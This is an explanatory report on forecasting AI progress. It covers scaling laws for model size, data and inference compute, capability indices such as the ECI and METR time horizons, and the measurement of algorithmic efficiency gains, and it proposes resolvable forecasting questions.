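# Forecasting what will drive AI progress after data, model size and inference compute

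## The three inputs that have driven AI progress, and what a further one would be

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what future AI systems will be able to do, and when, from the resources that go into them. These systems are mostly built around large language models, which are programs that learn from text how to continue it and use that ability to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Since 2020 these models have improved mainly because developers increased three inputs: model size, training data, and the computation used when a model runs. Researchers worked out the role of the first two between 2020 and 2022, and the third came to prominence in September 2024. *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of over 3,700 models, describes scale as the dominant factor in AI progress. It remains unclear how far these inputs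 can still grow, which will run short first, and what could add to them.

### How a model learns

A model is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training sets their values. The developer feeds in text split into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues converted 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word, for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

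Researchers score the result in two ways. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, has exam-style questions on 57 academic subjects, and guessing gives a score of 25%. Loss changes smoothly, which makes it easy to predict. Benchmarks are closer to what users care about, but they stop being useful for comparing models once scores approach the maximum.

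The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast collection of text and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine this base model by training it further on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Inference happens each time someone gives the finished model a question or a task.

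### Model size and data

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and measured how the loss fell. They found that it followed power laws, with each doubling of an input cutting the loss by a constant percentage (about 5% for parameters), as long as the other inputs were not in short supply. Returns shrank when only the model or only the dataset grew. The ratio of the network's depth to its width hardly mattered. Developers could now estimate how much a larger training run would reduce the loss before paying for it.

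In the same study, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more data. The field followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and the largest dense model of early 2022 had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

The advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute means about 3.2 times more of each. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every run, so results taken partway through looked worse than those from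 a run planned to end at that point. This skewed the comparison towards larger models and helped to steer two years of very expensive training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher but a different balance of size and data: 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%.

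Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit of computation). For each token, the forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which computes the corrections, takes about twice as many operations.

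For Chinchilla, the rule gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the formula gives a loss of about 1.94 (1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163). Training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same data would take ten times the compute and lower the loss only to about 1.89. An infinitely large model would eliminate the second term, but the loss would still be about 1.85. Data binds once a larger model barely lowers the loss and only more or better data can reduce it much further.

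| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| no limit | 1.4 trillion | no limit | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 | 1.92 |

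The differences look small because most of each figure is E, the unavoidable loss. The 2022 formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, so a gap of about 0.06 in loss corresponded to a difference of more than seven points on MMLU.

The last column of the table uses corrected constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated them from 240 data points read off a chart in the original paper, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, as the 2022 team confirmed, and the printed exponents were rounded too coarsely. The 2022 constants as printed imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected ones are consistent with the 20 used to train Chinchilla and supported by the 2022 paper's two other methods.

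The correction changes the conclusion of the worked example. With the old constants, ten times the data clearly helps more than ten times the parameters, but with the new ones the two help equally, and splitting the budget between them works better than spending it all on either. Under both sets of constants, there is a limit to what model size can do alone.

The formula is also limited to runs in which the model sees most of its data about once, and it is based on few runs at the largest scales. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, reports that differences in the form of the equation, the training set-up and the curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions. The general shape of the curve is more reliable than any particular constant.

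Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that budget leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some developers train small models on far more data than this ratio suggests, because small models are cheap to run.

### Inference compute

The formula leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. Accuracy rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute o1 used on each problem. Both charts showed compute on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains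 in accuracy required multiplying the compute repeatedly.

Extra inference compute raised scores on the 2024 exam, but it helped o1 more than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o. With one attempt per problem, OpenAI's results table lists GPT-4o at 9.3% (the accompanying text gives 12%) and o1 at 74.4%. That difference reflects both o1's new training and its longer reasoning. Giving each model 64 attempts and taking its most common answer better isolates the effect of inference compute. This raised GPT-4o's score by four points, to 13.4%, and o1's by nine, to 83.3%. With 1,000 attempts ranked by a learned scoring function, o1 reached 93%. GPT-4o gained little from extra attempts because voting helps only when a model already reaches the right answer fairly often.

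Selection matters as much as the number of attempts. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with further programming training under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allow 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when a selection procedure picked the submissions and would have averaged 156 with random picks. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without a selection procedure, because the contest's own grader did the selecting. Outside contests and tests, such a grader often doesn't exist.

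A developer pays for training once, but inference must be paid for with every answer. A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to produce one token, by the arithmetic behind the 6ND rule. A model of Chinchilla's size therefore needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and about a hundred times that if it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Users can limit the extra spending to hard problems, which is impossible with pretraining.

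By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers had adopted inference scaling, and improvements were increasingly coming from techniques applied after pretraining. More pretraining compute also continued to help. How far reinforcement learning, the other half of the o1 result, can grow depends on the supply of tasks to train on.

### Axis, multiplier, one-off improvement, bottleneck

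Model size, data and inference compute are scaling axes, which are inputs that a developer can increase over several orders of magnitude with a predictable gain. Public debate often confuses scaling axes with other things that improve models.

Chinchilla's change to the ratio of parameters to training tokens is an example of a one-off improvement. On the corrected constants, a developer limited to 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute to match its loss. A developer who already uses the right ratio can't get this saving again by spending more.

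A compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed for a given performance. In an example from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, a multiplier of 2 cuts the cost of scoring 40% on a coding task from $10 million to $5 million, and the cost of scoring 60% from $100 million to $50 million. Amodei counts new generations of chips as having the same effect. Keeping them separate is cleaner, since a better chip makes each FLOP cheaper but leaves the number of FLOP unchanged. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers since some reference date, which lets a forecaster combine progress from spending and progress from ideas in one measure.

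A large gain in the efficiency of one input doesn't mean that adding more of that input will stop helping. Assuming that it does is the most common mistake. If a method makes each FLOP ten times as productive, a developer with a large cluster can use it too, and will get further with it than a developer with a small one. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounts that when the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a model comparable to o1 at a fraction of the compute cost, it encouraged those who argued that frontier AI no longer needs massive amounts of advanced hardware. Their argument would hold only if the method stopped working at large scale, or if extra performance had lost its value.

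A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input that would currently help progress most if there were a little more of it. Which input is the bottleneck depends on how much there is of the others. Gopher's 300 billion tokens of data were too few for a model of its size, but would have been more than enough for a model with one billion parameters. Removing a bottleneck doesn't necessarily open a new axis. A new power station, for example, may let a developer run more chips, which gives further progress along existing axes. Those axes differ in headroom, meaning how far an input can still grow before supply, cost or physics stops it.

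### Counting the axes, and the candidates for another

People list the drivers of AI progress differently. Bengio and colleagues name compute, algorithms and data, but elsewhere in the same volume they write of scaling pretraining, post-training and inference. The first list is of resources and the second is of the stages at which developers spend compute. Training compute needn't be counted separately from model size and data, since it is roughly six times their product. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, has added a "fourth scaling law", agentic scaling, in which many agents communicate with one another continuously (Computer Weekly, 2026). An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner.

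Whether agents are a fourth input or another way of spending inference compute is partly a matter of labels. A more useful test is whether ten times more of the new input produces a predictable gain that spending the same compute in the old ways would not.

There are six main candidates, though not all would count as an axis in this sense. Better algorithms, together with better selection of training data, get more performance out of each FLOP. Synthetic data, which a model generates or rewrites, could stand in for human writing if that runs short. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Agents might extend what a trained model can do by letting it use tools, work with many copies of itself and learn on the job. Hardware limits how fast everything that needs compute can advance, and Epoch AI estimates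 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Automated research would hand parts of AI development to AI systems, which could speed up work on the other five.

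## Turning the question into one that can be forecast

Forecasts of which of the six candidates will drive AI progress next can't be scored if the question is left that open. Suppose a forecaster picks agents, and over the next two years agents spread and models improve. The forecaster will claim success, while a critic will credit larger training runs. Judges can settle a question only if it specifies an outcome that someone will measure, a date and a threshold. If the question is about causes, it also needs a comparison case, which is the result expected if the proposed driver added nothing.

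The comparison case is the easiest part of a forecasting question to leave out. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. According to Epoch AI, which computes the index, the record score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. A forecast that the record will rise in 2027 would come true on either trend. Setting a threshold between the two trends would at least separate fast progress from slow.

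Even then, the cause can remain unclear. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the trend in record scores as of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation because they set every new record after that October, but the researchers' automated search for the date when progress sped up gave April 2024, five months before o1. The same procedure also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

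### Three measures of progress

Loss is the easiest of the three to forecast, but it only lets us compare models tested on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. It also misses much of what users notice, since a reasoning model can solve far more problems than its base model without predicting ordinary web text any better. Loss can't fall below a certain floor, which is 1.82 in the corrected Chinchilla formula. That figure applies to only one collection of text, so we can't use it to estimate how much further the loss of 2026 models can fall.

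The ECI deals with a different problem: benchmarks wear out, and models from different years have often taken different tests. Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, linked the benchmarks through the models they have in common. In their formula, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a 90% interval for each model. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August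 2025) has 150.

The current version covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI uses each model's best score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort, so the ECI can't show whether a rise comes from more inference compute, better training or both. A single number also hides differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives it 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the index overestimates some models because developers can train towards particular benchmarks.

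The ECI has no maximum, but its precision depends on a supply of benchmarks that the best models haven't mastered. The index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8. That range equals more than five months of progress at the recent pace and is twice as wide as the interval for o3, released in April 2025. It is wider partly because Claude Fable 5 is further from the two models that fix the scale. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data. GPT-5.6 Sol has 161 points in one edition and 162 in another.

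METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures their progress by how long the tasks they can complete take humans. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. An agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks, usually six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks take humans longer. The 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the curve crosses 50%.

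The result measures how hard a task an agent can do, not how long it can work unattended. An agent also doesn't reliably finish every task shorter than its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A related result in METR's *Notes* suggests how much this matters: project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' repairs that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

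Of the three measures, the time horizon has most clearly reached its ceiling. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Its progress report for February (METR, 2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated, and in May it added a warning to its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable. When an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the range of the data, so small changes in the fit greatly change the estimated time horizon.

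When the ECI launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. METR's time horizon is now one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI presents the ECI as a linear scale, on which a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, however, that no existing measure has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. A forecaster can avoid most of this dispute by asking when a score will pass a threshold, rather than whether one model is "twice as capable" as another. For forecasts beyond 2026, the ECI is currently the most usable of the three, provided the question specifies what happens if the scale changes.

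### Four tests for a candidate axis

An outcome measure makes it possible to check whether a proposed input deserves to count as a scaling axis. Four tests cover most of what matters:

1. Can developers increase the input? It has to be a quantity that they can multiply by ten, and then by ten again. A one-off improvement such as Chinchilla's better ratio of data to parameters fails here.
2. Has anyone measured the gain over at least two orders of magnitude? Over a shorter range, a steady trend looks much like one that is about to flatten.
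3. How much headroom remains?
4. What does each further gain cost? METR (2026), in a survey of ways to measure agents, describes two common patterns. In one, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points. In the other, a power law, it multiplies the score by the same factor. The first gets expensive much sooner.

Inference compute passes the first test easily. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models token budgets between 1.4 and 625 times the usual ones, depending on the benchmark. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The table shows the average gain for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Its last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

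| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
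| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench appear to rise little, but the token budget grew by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. HealthBench scores barely rose even though the budget became more than 600 times larger. The FrontierMath result is less reliable than it looks because the sample had only 12 problems. The average gain was between one and two problems, and it varied widely between models.

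The longest range for the second test comes from repeated sampling, in which a model answers the same problem many times. As METR recounts, Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic checker, the usual ways of picking an answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts. McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that the larger budget added 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when it didn't. Inference compute therefore passes this test for problems with checkable answers, but the case for other problems is weaker.

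Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, capacity would grow tenfold in about 18 months, which would allow ten times as many tokens per task only if the number of tasks stayed the same. The case for using more tokens is weaker on cost, because the gains can be small. On SWE-Bench Pro, an extra 14 million tokens per attempt raised the score by 0.3 points.

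How much extra tokens help also depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller token budgets, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. Better training makes extra inference compute more useful, so a forecaster can't judge the effect of either alone.

### What it means for an input to bind

An input's marginal return is the gain in the outcome from spending one more dollar on it. The binding constraint is the input with the highest marginal return. An input can be scarce or expensive without being the binding constraint, because more of it may add little, or its price may be so high that a dollar would add more if spent on another input.

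For example, doubling either the parameters or the training tokens of DeepMind's Gopher model would have doubled its training compute. By the corrected loss formula, doubling the parameters would have lowered the loss by about 0.011, and doubling the tokens by about 0.030. Leaving aside the cost of collecting more text, a dollar spent on training with more data would therefore have lowered the loss nearly three times as much as a dollar spent on training a larger model, so data was the binding constraint.

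METR's survey applies the same rule to a budget divided between agents and people. Money should go to agents until another dollar would achieve more with a person, and then to people. If money could always move freely between inputs, their marginal returns would even out and no input would stay a bottleneck for long. A lasting difference in returns means that something prevents the shift, such as a factory that takes years to build. A question about bottlenecks therefore also needs a date, because an input can be a bottleneck this year, when more of it can't be bought in time at any price, and stop being one once new supply arrives.

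### How easily one input can replace another

As one input grows, its marginal return usually falls, and the speed of that fall depends on how well it can replace the others. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which buyers shift their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. For two equally weighted inputs X and Z, the standard constant-elasticity formula for output Y is:

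Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The formula is undefined at σ = 1, because ρ is zero, but output approaches √(XZ) as σ approaches 1. When σ is near zero, output depends almost entirely on the smaller input.

Suppose X and Z both start at 1, so that output is also 1, and X then rises tenfold while Z stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and output rises to (½ × 3.16 + ½)², or about 4.3. With an elasticity of 1, output rises to the square root of 10, or about 3.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to only 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Output can never exceed 2 in this case, however large X becomes, because the 0.5 from Z stays in the denominator.

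| Elasticity of substitution | Output with X raised tenfold | Output with X raised a hundredfold | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

Elasticities of 0.8 and 1 give fairly similar results over a tenfold increase. Over larger increases the results diverge, and only those for 0.8 have an upper limit. Data from a period of modest growth may therefore fit both elasticities, even though they imply very different long-run outcomes.

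Elasticity can also determine which input is the bottleneck, so two forecasters who agree on every quantity and price can still name different bottlenecks if they assume different elasticities. After X has grown tenfold, one more unit of Z adds 3.2 times as much output as one more unit of X at an elasticity of 2, 10 times as much at 1 and 100 times as much at 0.5. If a unit of Z costs 20 times as much as a unit of X, a dollar still adds more output when spent on X at elasticities of 2 and 1, despite X's abundance. At 0.5, a dollar adds five times as much output when spent on Z.

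In AI the elasticity is hard to measure because the inputs have tended to grow together. Ho and colleagues met this problem when they tried to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger training runs. For AI research itself, published estimates range from near zero to well above 1. Forecasters who answer "which limit binds?" should therefore state the elasticity they assume and check whether their answer changes between, say, 0.5 and 2.

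### Three questions that judges could settle

Honest judges could disagree about how to resolve some existing forecasting questions. On the prediction-market site Manifold, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* allows the person resolving it to adjust the scores "as deemed appropriate" if their meaning changes. *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* accepts a new set of tasks if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty". Both clauses are sensible, but the following questions replace such judgements with rules.

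1. **Will the highest general ECI score be at least 179 on 31 December 2027?** Judges use Epoch AI's central estimate in the last edition published by that date, rounded to a whole number. If the scale has changed, they convert it linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The question is void if that edition omits either model or if Epoch AI publishes no edition in 2027. Starting from 166 in September 2026, growth of 14 points a year leads to about 184 and growth of 6 points to about 174, so the threshold lies halfway between them.

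2. **Will models gain at least 10 percentage points, on average, when their budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task?** Judges use the first test published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2027 that reports both budgets on a benchmark of at least 100 tasks, without telling the models whether their answers are correct. If several benchmarks qualify, judges take the one with the most tasks, and the first alphabetically in a tie. They average over all models that score between 10% and 80% at the lower budget, since a model near the top has little left to gain. The question is void if no test or no model qualifies by 31 December 2027. In the 2026 study, the corresponding gain on 12 FrontierMath problems was 11.4 points.

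3. **Will the AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2027 have at least 2.5 times the total computing power of those sold in the last quarter of 2026?** Judges take both figures from the latest estimate that Epoch AI publishes by 30 June 2028, counting all manufacturers and using central values. The question is void if that estimate lacks either quarter. The threshold matches the yearly growth since 2024. A "no" together with rising chip prices would point to a shortage of supply, while a "no" with falling prices would point to weaker demand.

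## Measuring how much progress comes from better algorithms and better data selection

Researchers measure better algorithms and better datasets by their compute multipliers, meaning how many times more compute the old method would have needed for the same result. These multipliers are harder to measure than the supply of computing power, which analysts can estimate by counting the AI chips sold in a quarter. Developers rarely train a model with outdated methods at today's scale, so researchers have to estimate how well such a model would have performed.

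Some researchers fit a trend to published models. Others retrain small models with single improvements removed, or train old and new recipes on old and new data. Their estimates of progress range from about 1.6x to 6x a year, and much of the disagreement arises because the methods hold different things constant.

### Fitting a trend to published models

For each published model, researchers collect the training compute, a performance score and the release date. They can then pick a performance level and track, year by year, the least compute any model needed to reach it. Alternatively, they can write an equation in which performance depends on effective compute, and fit it to the collected data to estimate the rate of improvement.

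Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted such an equation in 2024 to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a saving of 2.8x a year and 22,000x over the period. The yearly figure, rounded to 3x, became the standard estimate, but it was never precise. In a 2026 Epoch AI review of the evidence, Ho, who led the study, gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x a year.

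In 2025 Ho and colleagues made a new estimate with the benchmark-based scale behind the ECI. They used this equation:

C = k · ln F + b

A model's capability can be modeled as C = k ln F + b, where F is its training compute and b captures the quality of its algorithms and data. The slope k is the capability gained when ln F rises by one. Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share a training recipe. Enough data was found for only twelve, from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and the average k was 0.168. With k fixed, b can be calculated from a model's capability and compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Record capability rose by 0.55 units a year on the same scale, so better algorithms and data account for a little over half of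 the rise and larger training runs for the rest.

The main weakness of these estimates is that they depend on k. The first two Llama generations imply savings of 5x and 4x a year, but the third implies 20x because its k is lower, so compute explains less of the progress and algorithms explain more. Across all three, the 95% intervals run from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

Trend fits have other problems that more data on Llama wouldn't solve. The 2024 equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data on a given date. Parker Whitfill objected that they clearly don't, and that the resulting bias could be large in either direction. In one case, the true growth rate would be nine times slower. Comparing two individual models can also produce absurd trends. Epoch AI's review notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth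 of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly reduction gives a 244-million-fold reduction over a year.

Developers also seldom publish how much compute they spend on post-training, so these fits mostly describe pretraining. Ho's best guess for all of training is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He finds even that rate hard to reconcile with actual models. It would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although their designs don't look that different.

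### Retraining models with single changes removed

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for changes that could together account for the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablations, replacing one modern component at a time with its predecessor while keeping everything else the same, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss on text held back from training. The components included the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the learning-rate schedule and the method for encoding each token's position in the text.

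Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Relative to an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017, the individual savings multiply to 21.7x, but a model with all the changes saved only 7.9x. Components probably work best with others of their own generation, so putting one old part into a new model does extra damage. Adding rough figures from other studies for three untested changes (2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens) brings the total to about 76x, which is roughly 290 times smaller than the 2024 estimate.

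A public contest gives a similarly modest rate. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on fixed data in the least time, and every record-setting program is published. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, combined these records with the history of GPT-2 and estimated that the FLOP needed fell by about 1.6x a year between 2019 and 2026. Better use of the hardware, which saves time but not FLOP, contributed only about 1.1x from 2024 onwards. The contest rewards tricks that suit one small model and one target, and its founder has said that some of them are unlikely to work at larger scales, so 1.6x may be too high for general use. The estimate also excludes gains from better data, because the rules hold the data fixed.

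### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues' explanation for the missing factor is that some improvements save more compute the more of it a developer uses. The main example is the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what came before, while a Transformer lets each token draw directly on earlier ones. The researchers trained both types at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss L at each level of compute C:

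L = 1.9 + A / C^α

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a loss of 4.4, which takes larger runs, it needed 29 times as much. A Transformer with its post-2017 components removed had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so those components reduce the compute needed by a roughly constant factor, whatever the size of the run.

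The gain from Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data also depends on scale. Kaplan and colleagues' advice was close to optimal for the small models they trained and got worse as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues use the 2022 loss constants to derive a formula for the compute wasted by following that advice. It gives a multiplier of about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.8 at 10²¹, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³. With the corrected constants, the multiplier at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP falls to about 2.4, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it still grows with compute.

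Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute level they assign to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at this breakdown:

| Change | Compute multiplier at 2023 scale | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the three gains multiply. The total gain averages 2.1x a year over eleven years. The 2024 estimate is 6.5 times as large as this total, and better data or untested improvements might explain the difference. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only about 20x. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved more, by about 32x in ten years.

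These totals rest on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight older graphics chips. The 2023 compute level is more than four orders of magnitude higher. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its measured value, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x. The comparison may also have favored the Transformer, because the field spent years learning how to scale Transformers and little has been written about scaling LSTMs. An earlier version of the same paper put the total at 6,930x. The close match with the 2024 estimate is therefore weak evidence. The difference in slope is better supported than any of the totals because it appears within the range of the experiments.

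Scale dependence also undermines the idea of a single rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose developers keep training the same mixture-of-experts Transformer and only increase its compute, by 4.1x a year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x. Measured progress is therefore 63% or zero a year depending on the baseline, even though developers have invented nothing new. A claim that "algorithms improve by 3x a year" is incomplete without the baseline algorithm and the amount of compute at which the two are compared.

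### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

An experiment published in September 2026 tested datasets, which neither the ablations nor the speedrun did. The experimenters combined seven published model recipes, one for each period between 2019 and 2025, with seven public text collections. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which contains pages that a trained classifier picked as useful from a far larger web crawl. They trained all 49 combinations with about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, and selected ones with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

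Loss doesn't allow a fair comparison between models trained on different data, so the experimenters scored every model on ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. To calculate a multiplier, they found the least compute a newer combination of algorithms and data needed to match an older combination's score.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Comparing the 2019 recipe on 2019 data directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data gives a joint gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would overstate this as 44x.

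| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Better recipe | 1.24x | 3.7x |
| Better data | 1.51x | 12.0x |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 1.87x | 44x |
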